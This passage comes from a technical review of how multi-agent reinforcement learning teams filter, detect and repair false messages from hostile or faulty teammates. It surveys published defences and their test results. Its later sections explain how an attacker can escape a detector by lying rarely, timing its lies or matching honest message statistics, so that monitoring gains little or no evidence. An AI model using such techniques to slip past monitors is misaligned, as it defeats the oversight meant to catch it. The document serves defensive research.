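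The team first learns to act and communicate with no attacker present. Yu and colleagues then replace a third of the messages with random vectors and another third with vectors computed to make the best action less likely. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the receiver would choose without an attack, meaning that the message's score for that action is higher than its average score over all actions. The resulting training set has about 300,000 labelled examples.

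In the crossing example, again with invented numbers, car B's own score favours driving on by 0.2, and a message from car D adds another 0.2. An honest warning from A would favour braking by 3.0, leaving a 7% chance that B drives on. A's lie instead favours driving on by 3.0, which raises the chance to 97%. If the classifier cuts the lie's weight to 0.1, the chance falls to 67%. Even at weight 0 it is still 60%, because removing the lie doesn't give B the warning it needed.

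The classifier also uses less context than it could. The memory vector depends only on the receiver's own observations, so it contains no earlier messages, and $w_j$ doesn't depend on what other senders report. If car A denies that it is approaching the crossing and car D reports that it is, D's report doesn't change the weight of A's message.

Sun and colleagues outline a test that compares senders in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. They train a policy that reads one message at a time and compute the action it would choose after each message. A sender is more suspicious the further the action chosen from its message is from the median across senders. In a trial with two hacked senders and six honest ones, the hacked senders had larger average deviations over twenty episodes.

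An average over twenty episodes can expose a persistent attacker, but it doesn't show that the test would catch a single false message. If an honest sender is the only agent that sees a danger, its message would also lead to an unusual action, so the test could discard the most valuable message of the episode.

### Filling in messages that never arrived

Most designs that use context to produce a substitute for a message come from research on lost messages, where the receiver knows what is missing. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) presents the best documented of these, MARO, which was developed for agents that share their raw observations. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, takes all agents' observations at one step and predicts a Gaussian for how each agent's observation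 will change by the next. During training, the network receives every observation. Afterwards, each agent runs its own copy on the observations it receives and fills in the missing ones with predictions, which are then used in making the next predictions.

Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six tasks, each with four learning algorithms, and randomly varied the share of observations that got through from one episode to the next. By their count, MARO equalled or beat all alternatives in 22 of the 24 combinations. In one task, four agents had to reach landmarks, but each could see positions along only one axis. With the learning algorithm QMIX, agents that never communicated scored −1,133. Agents trained on complete information scored −1,146 when zeros replaced missing observations. MARO scored −850.

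MARO performed poorly under heavy message loss. In a foraging task, it scored 0.44 with QMIX, compared with 0.59 for agents that had trained with random gaps and filled them with zeros. Santos and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to action policies that had not been trained to rely almost entirely on predictions. When they trained MARO with random gaps too, its score rose to 0.60. A team whose filter will replace messages should therefore probably train with replaced messages, though they also found tasks where this made results worse.

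MARO's predictor is trained to be equally accurate at every step. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes capacity on random exploration and on behaviour the team has already abandoned. They multiply the prediction error at each step by a weight proportional to $\max(0,\ 1 + \lambda \hat A)$, where $\hat A$ is the advantage, as in PPO. With their setting of $\lambda = 1$, a step with advantage 1 counts twice as much as an average one, and a step with advantage −1 or lower doesn't count.

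The following average returns compare the two predictors when no messages got through:

| Task | MARO | Value-aware version | All messages received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee (one agent sees the target, the other sees positions) | −102.6 | −37.5 | about −24 |
| One-axis navigation, 2 agents | −213.8 | −188.9 | −153.8 |
| One-axis navigation, 4 agents | −1,264.4 | −1,133.6 | −834.4 |
| Navigation without seeing teammates | −422.0 | −424.6 | −423.4 |
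| SpeakerListener (one agent guides another to a target) | −27.0 | −27.4 | −27.2 |

The new weighting recovered 83% of the loss in HearSee but only 30% in the four-agent navigation task. MARO had no loss to recover in the last two tasks. The weighting may not account for all of the gain, because the value-aware predictor trained on batches of 10 and the original on batches of 32.

This partly solves a problem with Xue and colleagues' reconstructor, which never learns which errors matter to the receiver. But the advantage measures how well a step went, not how much harm a wrong prediction would do. A step that ends in an unexpected crash gets little or no weight, so the predictor learns least about the situations an attacker would try to create.

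Neither MARO nor the value-aware version has a detector, and both studies test only random message loss. A receiver could use MARO to filter messages by comparing each incoming observation with the predicted Gaussian, flagging any whose distance exceeds a threshold, and replacing those with the mean. False observations below the threshold would still enter the history and could distort later predictions.

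Some designs phase out messages during training, so a team that learns to work without them has none that can be corrupted. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) train each agent to reconstruct a weighted sum of its teammates' internal states from its own observations and actions. The agent first acts on the real sum, which training gradually replaces with the reconstruction until no real messages remain. Li and colleagues report that these teams come close to, and sometimes surpass, teams that keep communicating. Liu, Jiang and Wang (2024), in *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do much the same using a short buffer of the agent's recent observations and actions.

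Related methods fill in missing information other than messages. *PAGNet* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole environment's state from the observations agents share, and *RMIO* (2024) uses a learned model of the environment to fill in an agent's own lost observation.

### Why the best replacements matter least

Context-based filters are limited by how well the context predicts the message. For example, let the honest message $m$ be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x$ summarise the receiver's context on the same scale. If $m$ and $x$ are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, the best replacement for $m$ is $rx$, and its error has variance $1 - r^2$. A detector with a three-sigma threshold flags any message further than $3\sqrt{1-r^2}$ from $rx$, so it wrongly flags about 0.3% of honest messages.

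| Correlation $r$ | Variance lost by replacing the message | Distance from the prediction an attacker can reach unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 2.86 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.42 |

The distances are in standard deviations of the honest message. At $r = 0.9$, a replacement loses 19% of the variance, and an attacker can move the message up to 1.31 standard deviations from its expected value. At $r = 0.3$, a replacement loses 91%, and the attacker's limit is 2.86, only slightly below the 3.00 that a detector with no context would allow.

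The variance $1 - r^2$ is also the part of the message that would have been new to the receiver. If replacing a message loses only 19% of its content, the receiver already had the other 81%. A receiver therefore has less need for messages that it can rebuild more accurately.

Santos and colleagues saw a version of this when choosing their tasks. Sharing observations gave no advantage in some standard benchmarks, even when every message arrived, so they left those benchmarks out. Huang and Zhou (2023) found the same relationship in *QMNet*, which aims to save radio bandwidth. They define a message's importance as how much it changes the receiver's output, and observe that agents with less important messages tend to be in stable, predictable situations. Their system transmits the important messages and predicts the rest, which saves a further 40% of wireless resources at a traffic junction.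 But their scheduler omits the predictable messages, whereas an attacker would target the unpredictable ones, so the saving is weak evidence of how well prediction would repair the damage from an attack.

A replacement message that adds no information can still be useful, because the action policy was trained on inputs in a particular form. In the one-axis navigation task, agents that filled gaps with zeros had the same history available as MARO's agents, but did no better than agents that never communicated. Much of the benefit of a replacement comes from presenting the available context in a form the policy was trained to use.

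Lost variance also doesn't directly determine how much return is lost. Car B should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 2%. If its context implies a 10% chance that A is about to enter the crossing, B should clearly brake, even though it is still very unsure what A's honest message would be. But B's policy would probably respond to the conditional mean as if A were far away, as it did with the trained reconstructor's average. A reconstructor that outputs only its best guess can therefore discard evidence of danger that the context contained.

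### Redundancy in other messages and in the past

The trade-off is less severe than it appears in the table, because a receiver can use other agents' messages as well as its own observations to predict a suspect message. Suppose the suspect message has a correlation of 0.6 with the receiver's own value and 0.6 with a third agent's message, and those two have a correlation of 0.2. The receiver's own value alone leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding the third agent's message reduces this to 40%. The receiver may badly need information about the crossing, but it may be able to get it from an agent other than A.

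This protection works only if the other senders are honest. In the example, the conditional mean gives a weight of 0.5 to both the receiver's own value and the third agent's report. If the receiver's own value is 1 and the third agent truthfully reports 0.5, the replacement is 0.75. If the third agent lies and reports 2, the replacement becomes 1.5. A filter that assumes at most one liar, as in the 13-hypothesis version of Mitchell and colleagues' model, has no hypothesis for this case, which has two.

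Earlier messages are another source of redundancy, and they can make even a vital message easy to replace. In SpeakerListener, the listener moves but can't see which target to approach. With the learning algorithm MAPPO, Santos and colleagues measured a return of −59.6 for agents that never communicated and −25.2 for MARO with partial communication. This is probably because the target stays the same throughout an episode and Santos and colleagues let every observation through at the first step, so the listener needed the speaker only once and could then rely on memory.

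When the world changes, memory of past messages helps only for a limited time. Suppose a message has a correlation of 0.98 with the one a step earlier, and older messages add nothing. A replacement based on the last trusted message then leaves 4% of the variance unexplained after one step, 33% after ten and 87% after fifty. Memory can therefore help replace messages corrupted by a brief fault or an occasional attack, but it offers little protection against a sender that has been hostile since the start of a long episode.

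Li and colleagues found evidence that useful information can also be easier to reconstruct. On a StarCraft II map, they gave agents different kinds of extra information about the rest of the team. The full state of the game didn't help, and a plain average of teammates' internal states helped a little. A weighted sum that favoured the most relevant teammates helped much more, and agents could reconstruct it from their own observations with the smallest error. Nearby teammates see similar things and should usually attack the same enemy, so their intentions are both relevant and predictable. These errors are only roughly comparable, because squared error depends on the scale of what the network predicts.

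A designer can also make messages more redundant deliberately. Li and colleagues let the reconstruction error influence the network that produces the shared information, which pushes it towards content that receivers can rebuild. Methods that minimise communication, such as NDQ, instead remove whatever the receiver can do without, which leaves a context-based filter with less to check messages against.

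## Tests against attackers that ignore the filter

A filter is useful only if the team performs better with it, which takes an experiment to find out. The easiest experiments use a fixed attacker, which sends the same kind of message whatever the filter does.

A complete test needs four measurements: the team's performance with no attack ($N$), under attack ($A$), under attack with the filter ($F$), and with the filter but no attack. The first three give the share of the damage that the filter undoes:

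$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F - A}{N - A}$$

If an attack cuts a team's success rate from 90% to 70% and the filter raises it to 85%, the filter has recovered 75% of the loss. The fourth measurement shows how much false alarms hurt the team's performance. Few studies report all four measurements, and some focus on how well the detector flags attackers.

### A filter facing the attacker it trained on

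Xue and colleagues tested their detector and reconstructor with three communication methods, each under a restriction that real systems face. CommNet's messages arrived late, TarMAC's had a limited range, and NDQ's had to fit a limited bandwidth. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. The filter always faced the same frozen attacker in testing as in training.

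In the CommNet team's predator-prey game, three predators chase six prey on a 7×7 grid, and each predator sees only the 3×3 cells around it. A joint catch earns the team 10 points. A failed attempt loses no points in one version and 0.5 points in the other. The attacker cut the return by 40%, to 23, without the penalty and by 33%, to 20, with it, so the normal returns must have been about 38 and 30. Once the filter began training, the return climbed steadily back towards its normal level. Xue and colleagues plot this recovery but don't report the final return, so the share recovered is evidently high but can't be stated exactly.

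For TarMAC they used the traffic junction. The easy map has one crossing of two one-way roads and up to five cars. The hard map has four junctions of two-way roads and up to 20 cars. The success rates were:

| | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 94.9 ± 0.2% |
| Attack, no filter | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 88.8 ± 7.3% |
| Attack, with filter | 96.4 ± 1.4% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

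The recovered share is about 73% on both maps, but the evidence for it is good only on the easy map, where the intervals with and without the filter are far apart. On the hard map, the filter's gain of 4.5 points could easily be chance, because its standard error is roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on how Xue and colleagues computed their intervals. It is also unclear whether the attack did any damage on that map, since the attacked team's interval of 81.5% to 96.0% includes the normal rate. One hostile car among 20 may have too little influence for five runs to measure.

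The NDQ teams fought two kinds of StarCraft II battle. In the first, three exploding units have to strike together to kill an enemy that a medical unit keeps healing. In the second, only a scout knows where four enemies are, and it has to tell two fighters. Xue and colleagues describe the drop in win rate under attack as dramatic but give no figure. With the filter, the teams won about 60% of the first kind of battle and 55% of the second.

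The scout battle would be hard for a filter that predicts messages from context, since no other agent has the scout's information. A reconstructor that works from the corrupted message has a better chance if the attacker distorted the scout's report rather than replacing it. But Xue and colleagues picked the hostile agent at random and don't break the results down by agent. The 55% may therefore include runs in which the hostile agent was a fighter, whose messages matter less than the scout's.

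Xue and colleagues also added a fourth agent to each battle and made two of the four hostile. The two attackers learned to do damage in fewer training steps than a single attacker had needed. The filter still restored coordination, though it took many more steps to train. It can work with half the team hostile because it judges each message separately and doesn't rely on an honest majority. However, they assumed that the two attackers could not coordinate their false messages.

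### What the ablations compare

An ablation disables one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Xue and colleagues ran two ablations, each in three scenarios, one per communication method. As before, they trained the rest of the filter against a frozen attacker.

One ablation kept the detector but replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages. The teams hardly recovered, which shows that the choice of replacement for a flagged message matters. The ablation doesn't show that reconstruction beats discarding the message, because a random message is worse than none. Suppose honest messages are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing one with 0 gives an expected squared error of 1, while replacing it with an unrelated draw from the same distribution gives 2, because the draw adds its own variance to that of the lost message.

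The other ablation removed the detector and reconstructed the message of a randomly chosen agent. The defence again performed poorly. In a team of three with one attacker, a random choice hits the attacker only a third of the time, so two thirds of the corrupted messages get through unrepaired. Almost any detector would do better. A more demanding comparison would send every message through the reconstructor, which had already been trained to leave honest messages unchanged. If that worked as well as the full filter, the detector would be unnecessary.

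The ablations show that both modules beat a random substitute, but not whether a simpler filter would do as well. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compared correction with discarding in teams of language-model agents. Isolating flagged agents instead of correcting them left detection unchanged but cut task completion from 98% to 68%. Xue and colleagues also don't report how often their detector raised false alarms, or how the filter affected a team that wasn't under attack.

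### Random messages and a much weaker result

Ma and colleagues tested the population-trained version of the filter against an attacker that needs no training at all. It replaces messages with random ones from within the valid range. They used two communication methods in which agents learn whom to talk to, T2MAC and I2C. These are the win rates for T2MAC:

| Task | No attack | Random messages | Random messages, with filter | Recovered share |
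|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 81.2% | 32.1% | 36.7% | 9% |
| Cooperative navigation | 87.4% | 37.7% | 42.6% | 10% |
| Traffic junction | 91.7% | 43.6% | 49.1% | 11% |
| Predator-prey | 88.6% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 2% |

With I2C, the recovered share ranged from 5% to 17%. These are far below the 73% at the easy junction in the original study.

Much of the gap may come from the attack. No reconstructor can recover a message that the attacker has replaced outright, so at best the filter leaves the team about where it would be without those messages. Ma and colleagues don't report how the teams perform without communication, so it is unclear how close the filter came to this limit. The filter had also learned from trained attackers, and random messages may have been unlike anything in its training.

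Two other defences did better under the same attack, so the limit can't fully explain the filter's results. Sun and colleagues' majority vote over small subsets of messages beat the filter in all eight combinations of method and task, by 2 to 8 points. Ma and colleagues' own defence, which reached win rates of 66% to 74%, retrains the team while an adversary blocks the most important communication channels, so the agents learn not to depend on a few of them. A team trained this way loses less when messages become useless, whereas a filter has to work with a team that still needs them. Ma and colleagues had a reason to want the rival filter to do badly, and may have tuned it less carefully than its designers did. Still, theirs is the only one of these tests in which anyone other than the designers ran the filter.

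### Filters that use context

Mitchell and colleagues reported all four measurements for their correlation-based filter, and compared it with two simpler ones. One rejects any message whose magnitude exceeds a limit. The other asks how plausible each message is on its own, without comparing it with other agents' messages. In the task where six agents pool their views of a photograph to tell aeroplanes from cars, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The honest agents' accuracy was:

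| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% |
| Magnitude limit | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Plausibility of each message alone | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Correlation between messages | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% |

The naive attacker reduced the unprotected agents to guessing. The correlation filter undid all of that damage, and the magnitude limit undid nearly all of it, because a naive attacker sends extreme messages that almost any check can catch. The cautious attacker is a better test because its messages stay within the normal range. The magnitude limit gave those messages full weight and left accuracy at 56.3%. The correlation filter kept accuracy at 73.5%, a recovered share of 93%. This attacker had been optimised against the check on individual messages, and accuracy with that check was 54.0%. Comparing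 messages with each other therefore accounts for most of the filter's advantage.

Accuracy also changes the picture of how dangerous the attackers are. Measured by loss, the naive attacker looked far worse than the cautious one, with an increase of 578% against 62%. In accuracy the two are less than five points apart. The loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it separates attackers that cause nearly the same number of mistakes. (The discussion in Mitchell and colleagues' paper gives 678% for the naive attacker, which doesn't match their results. It is the attacked loss as a percentage of the normal loss, 3.44 against 0.508, where the increase is 578%.)

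The faulty agent did too little harm for the test to show much about the filter. It lowered the unprotected agents' accuracy by 0.8 points, and the filter recovered half of that, but sampling error alone is about one point with 2,000 test images. The filter's apparent gain of 1.2 points when there was no attacker could also be sampling error. The figures do support the conclusion that the filter does little or no harm to an honest team, since the loss rose by only 0.1%.

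The filter depends on the designer's assumption about how many attackers there could be. Mitchell and colleagues varied this in a team of eight, with cautious attackers:

| Attackers present | Filter assumes at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

Accuracy drops sharply as soon as there is one attacker more than the filter allows for, because none of its hypotheses then matches the truth. Overestimating the number of attackers does much less harm. Allowing for three when there is one lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. It also takes more computation, since the number of joint hypotheses for eight agents grows from 17 with at most one attacker to 129 with at most two and 577 with at most three. Designers should therefore overestimate the number of attackers if they have enough computing power.

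Mitchell and colleagues also tested the filter in the grid-coverage task, where a self-interested agent learns to send messages that keep five honest agents away from cells it wants. They measured coverage after 58 steps, the time six agents would need to cover the grid if each reached a new cell at every step. Without the filter, the team covered 64% as much as a fully cooperative team, about the same as agents that moved at random without communicating. With the filter, the team covered 92% as much, so the filter recovered 78% of the lost coverage. By a later checkpoint, the self-interested agent had covered 4.3 times as much as the average honest agent without the filter, and 0.82 times as much with it.

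Most of the 8% still missing with the filter on comes from the self-interested agent. It covered 8.6% of the area, while each honest agent covered 11.3%, compared with 11.7% in a cooperative team. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this loss to the self-interested agent's movements, which a message filter can't correct.

They compared this with a simple robust alternative, in which the receiver takes the median of its neighbours' messages instead of the sum. The median discards extreme values, but also most of the information in honest agents' messages. With no attacker present, it cut the team's coverage to 71% of normal, a drop that testing only under attack would have missed. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tested a simplified version of the correlation filter against a fixed self-interested agent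 in this environment. It did about as well as their own defence, which treats agents as untrustworthy when their actions don't fit their messages.

Yu and colleagues went further than the other designers in one respect: they tested their reliability classifier on attacks that it had not met in training. It had learned from random replacements and from one kind of gradient attack, which uses the network's own derivatives to find a harmful message. The test used four others:

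- Gaussian noise.
- The most harmful of ten random messages.
- A one-step gradient attack.
- A five-step gradient attack.

Like the attack used in training, the gradient attacks aimed to make the receiver's best action less likely, so they differed from it mainly in method. Yu and colleagues do not make clear whether the gradient attacks took the classifier's weights into account. If the attacks did, these attackers were partly adaptive.

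Each test involved five agents. In one task, agents search a field for food and tell each other about food they find but can't use. In another, they search a grid for a single stationary prey. In the third, each agent knows where its own treasure is but has to get others to collect it, so messages carry information the receiver can't get any other way. For each setting, Yu and colleagues trained five models, ran 500 episodes and measured the time taken to finish.

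They report that their system performed best overall, ahead of adversarial training (in which the team trains under attack) and Sun and colleagues' majority vote. The majority vote slowed the team down badly even with no attack, because a consensus leaves out anything that only one agent knows. This fits the idea that a filter's value depends on what it does to rare, informative messages. But the comparison included no system that repairs messages, so it provides no evidence for Yu and colleagues' view that reducing a message's influence is more practical than correcting it.

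They also replaced their classifier with an ideal one that always gave the correct label. With 30% of messages under attack, the ideal version did best, and the real classifier came closer to it in tasks where its precision and detection rate were higher. No real detector could fully close this gap, because the correct label depends on what the receiver would have done without an attack, so the ideal classifier's labels in effect reveal which action to take.

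### Filters fitted to finished teams

Retraining a team to suit a filter takes a lot of compute, so some designers instead add a filter to a team that is already trained. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this for simulated traffic lights. Each agent controls one intersection in a grid of 25 or 100, and a learned communication policy selects which neighbours' messages it uses.

After a whole run, the detector assesses each agent rather than each message, using two kinds of evidence. The first is behaviour. The system sorts all observations into eight groups and records how each agent moves between combinations of observation group and action. A compromised light that always shows the same phase has an unusually simple pattern. The second is how far an agent's attention to its neighbours departs from a preset sparse level. The Isolation Forest algorithm, which needs no labelled attacks, then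 scores each agent by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest.

Murimi compromised 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents. Some always chose the same phase, some coordinated on a common phase, and some received inverted or noisy observations. None of these attacks alters a message directly, although bad observations affect what an agent communicates. The best results were high:

| Grid | Attack on 10% of agents | Best detector | AUC | F1 |
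|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 agents | Inverted observations | Average of the two scores | 0.843 | 0.50 |
| 25 agents | Coordinated phase | Behaviour only | 0.917 | 0.48 |
| 100 agents | Fixed phase | Both kinds of evidence in one model | 0.982 | 0.76 |
| 100 agents | Coordinated phase | Both kinds of evidence in one model | 0.982 | 0.78 |

These are selected conditions, and no single detector produced all four results. Across all attacks and shares of compromised agents, the single model with both kinds of evidence had an average AUC of 0.581 on the small grid and 0.727 on the large one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detector that scored 0.843 did not perform consistently across grid sizes. For inverted observations, it averaged 0.752 on the small grid but 0.388 on the large one, which is worse than guessing and means it tended to rate honest agents as more suspicious than compromised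 ones.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Murimi gave the detector the number of compromised agents and had it flag that many, which makes precision and detection rate about equal. On the large grid, an F1 of 0.78 therefore means that about eight of the ten flagged lights were compromised. On the small grid, about half of the flags were wrong. The number of compromised agents wouldn't be available in deployment. If one light in 100 were compromised and the detector kept its false-alarm rate from the large grid, about 2.4%, only a quarter of its flags would be right.

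Detecting attacks did not reliably improve traffic. Murimi tried cutting the communication links of flagged agents, but this failed to meet the preset success criteria across all conditions, and in one condition with noisy observations it did statistically significant harm. Cutting links can only partly counter an attack on actions, because a traffic light stuck on one phase keeps obstructing traffic whether or not neighbouring lights use its messages. Murimi therefore presents the method as a diagnostic tool and does not claim that it restores performance.

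A filter for drone swarms shows a wider gap between detection and recovery. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento (2025) trained three simulated drones to fly in a V formation in two dimensions. Each drone broadcasts its position and works out the others' positions relative to its own. Rudzītis and Chiumento then recorded 100 normal flights and computed features such as how much the data had changed since the last step and whether a drone's movement matched its reported velocity. The filter uses Local Outlier Factor, which flags data that lie in a sparser region than their nearest neighbours among the recorded examples, and replaces flagged data with an average of recent values.

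The test attacks were random noise, a constant offset and freezing, in which a drone keeps receiving an old message. The detector was almost perfect, with an F1 of 0.999. Yet the filter reduced the error in the formation by only 6.8% on average: 9.5% for noise, 6.8% for the offset and 3.8% for freezing.

Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest that freezing is hard to detect when the swarm changes slowly. That fits poorly with their F1 score, which is an average over all the attack types. The replacement value is a more likely cause. If a drone moves one metre per step, the average of its previous five positions is three metres behind its current position. A frozen message is also out of date, so replacing it with an average of old values may gain little. Projecting the recent trend forward should reduce the lag, but it did worse than averaging in their tests, perhaps because it relies on only two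 past values and exaggerates any error in them.

The filter helped least against freezing, which is also the hardest attack in this test to recognise from the message alone. The frozen message was true when the drone first sent it and became false only later.

The 6.8% reduction is hard to interpret because Rudzītis and Chiumento don't report the formation error without an attack. It would undo 75% of the damage if attacks raised the error from 10 to 11 units, but only 14% if they raised it from 10 to 20.

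The false-alarm rate is equally unclear. The designers set the detector to treat the most unusual 5% of normal data as abnormal. In a test with equal amounts of normal and corrupted data, a 5% false-alarm rate would limit the F1 to 0.976 even if the detector caught every attack. The reported 0.999 implies either far fewer false alarms than the setting should produce or a test made up almost entirely of corrupted data. The designers also chose the best of twelve feature sets by comparing F1 on the test attacks, so the detector's design benefited from knowledge of those attacks even though the detector never trained on any.

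### What a fixed attacker leaves untested

A good result against a fixed attacker is an upper limit on how well the filter does in the worst case. Write $R(f, a)$ for the team's expected return with filter $f$ and attacker $a$. For any attacker $a_0$ that the designer happens to test,

$$\min_a R(f, a) \le R(f, a_0).$$

The worst possible attacker does at least as much damage as the one tested, and possibly much more, so failures are more informative than successes. Accuracy fell to 57.8% with one more attacker than the defense can handle, which shows a weakness. The 75.2% accuracy against a naive attacker rules out few other weaknesses.

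A filter can even fail against an attacker no more capable than the one it trained on. In the invented example of four cars, the attacker's usual offset was (−1.5, 0.9, 0), and the reconstructor learned to subtract it. A second attacker, trained the same way from a different random start, might settle on (1.5, −0.9, 0). If the detector flagged its messages and the reconstructor made the same correction as before, the output would be off by (3, −1.8, 0), with four times the squared error of the attack itself. A well-trained reconstructor might leave these messages unchanged because they come from a different region, but it has no examples from which to learn the right correction. Xue and colleagues could have checked this by training several attackers and holding one back for the test. Each of their five seeds trains a new attacker and a new filter, so every filter is still tested only against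 the attacker it trained on.

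## What an attacker can do without being flagged

Nobody can test a filter against every possible attacker, but there are theoretical limits on what a filter can catch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so a filter that caught every attacker would have to reject honest messages too. They conclude that a filter should be judged by how much damage the strongest attack that bypasses it can do.

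A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and attacked inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, and the inputs that the detector flags are one such set. If an attacker reduces the distance to 0.01, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 2% of the attacker's messages.

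An attacker that sends exactly what an honest agent would send does no harm, so it has to send false messages that look plausible. If the detector reads only messages, the attacker just has to send each one about as often as honest agents do. If the detector also uses the receiver's context, the attacker has to reproduce the usual relationship between messages and that context.

### How fast evidence accumulates

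In this invented example, a junction is occupied 30% of the time. A sender with a clear view of it reports "occupied" or "clear" to a receiver whose own sensor is right 80% of the time. An honest sender always reports the truth, while a liar ignores the junction and sends "occupied" at random on 30% of steps.

A detector that reads only the messages never gains any evidence, because each message is equally likely from either sender. A detector that compares the message with the sensor does better:

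| Message | Sensor | Frequency if honest | Frequency if lying | Log of the ratio (lying/honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Occupied | 24% | 11.4% | −0.744 |
| Occupied | Clear | 6% | 18.6% | 1.131 |
| Clear | Occupied | 14% | 26.6% | 0.642 |
| Clear | Clear | 56% | 43.4% | −0.255 |

The last column is the evidence that one step provides, in units called nats. When the sender is lying, the average per step is

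$$0.114(-0.744) + 0.186(1.131) + 0.266(0.642) + 0.434(-0.255) \approx 0.186.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the liar's distribution from the honest one is 0.186 nats per step. Suppose the receiver accuses the sender once the observations so far are 1,000 times as probable under lying as under honesty. The chance that this rule ever accuses an honest sender is at most one in a thousand. The threshold is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats, so catching the liar takes about 6.91/0.186 ≈ 37 steps. By then the liar has reported an occupied junction as clear about eight times.

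The rule assumes that the sender has been lying from the start. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, consider attacks that begin at an unknown time. They use a known result that the worst-case average delay before detection is at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{I},$$

where $T$ is the average number of steps between false alarms and $I$ is the average evidence per step once the attack begins. The result holds when $T$ is large. A method called CUSUM comes close to this limit. It adds up the evidence, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. With one false alarm per million steps, the junction's liar would last about 74 steps.

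Russo and Proutiere use $I$ to define how stealthy an attack is. They criticise the usual practice of limiting how much an attacker can change a signal, because even a small change can be easy to detect if it doesn't fit how the system normally behaves.

### Why rare lies are hard to catch

Now suppose the liar sends a random message on only a tenth of steps, chosen at random, and tells the truth on the rest. The four frequencies become 22.74%, 7.26%, 15.26% and 54.74%, and the average evidence is

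$$0.2274\ln\tfrac{0.2274}{0.24} + 0.0726\ln\tfrac{0.0726}{0.06} + 0.1526\ln\tfrac{0.1526}{0.14} + 0.5474\ln\tfrac{0.5474}{0.56} \approx 0.00227.$$

Detection now takes about 6.91/0.00227 ≈ 3,040 steps. For small deviations, the evidence per step is roughly proportional to the square of how often the attacker lies, so an attacker that lies less often can tell more lies in total before being caught. This liar reports an occupied junction as clear about 64 times before the receiver catches it, compared with eight times for the constant liar.

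An attacker can do even more harm by choosing when to send false messages. If it sends a false "clear" on 1% of steps, always when the junction is occupied and the receiver is about to enter, the evidence falls to about 0.0004 nats per step and detection takes about 17,400 steps. By then the attacker has sent about 174 false messages, any of which could have caused a crash, which carries a 10-point penalty in the traffic junction's scoring. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) acknowledges that its own detector, which looks for unusual sequences of actions, has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows how it works could attack less often to avoid it.

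These calculations assume that steps are independent. In real traffic, a junction that is occupied now will probably still be occupied a moment later, and a sensor that misses a car may miss it again. Each further disagreement then adds less evidence, so detection takes longer. But the random liar would switch between "occupied" and "clear" more often than real traffic does, and even a message-only detector could flag this if it had memory. The liar could avoid this by replaying recorded honest messages.

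The sums also assume that the receiver never learns the truth. A crash after a "clear" is far stronger evidence than a disagreement with a noisy sensor, though it comes too late to prevent the first crash. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, analyse how a victim can detect an attack from its own payoffs alone. In their repeated game, a mediator such as a map server recommends an action to each player, and an attacker corrupts the recommendations. They derive the attacks that best trade off damage against detectability, and show that a generalised form of CUSUM is close to optimal against them when false alarms are heavily penalised. But rounds of their game are independent, and they note that no comparable analysis exists for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general.

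### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Comparing messages with the sensor doesn't help if the attacker knows the sensor's reading, because the attacker can then disagree with the sensor as often as an honest sender would. In 100 typical steps at the junction, the sensor reads "clear" on 62, but the junction is occupied on 6 of those. An honest sender would report "occupied" on those 6. The attacker instead reports "clear" on them and "occupied" on 6 random steps out of the other 56. The sensor reads "occupied" on the remaining 38 steps, but the junction is clear on 14 of those. An honest sender would report "clear" on those 14. The attacker instead reports "clear" on 14 random steps out of the other 24, and "occupied" on the rest of the 38.

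Every combination of message and sensor reading now occurs exactly as often as with an honest sender, so the detector gains no evidence however long it runs. Yet the attacker has hidden 20 of the 30 occupied steps, nearly as many as the 21 the random liar hid. Those 20 include all 6 steps where the sensor missed the danger and the receiver most needed the message.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, develop this idea for a single agent whose observations an attacker can replace. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of everything the agent normally observes and does over an episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack minimises the victim's return subject to

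$$D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

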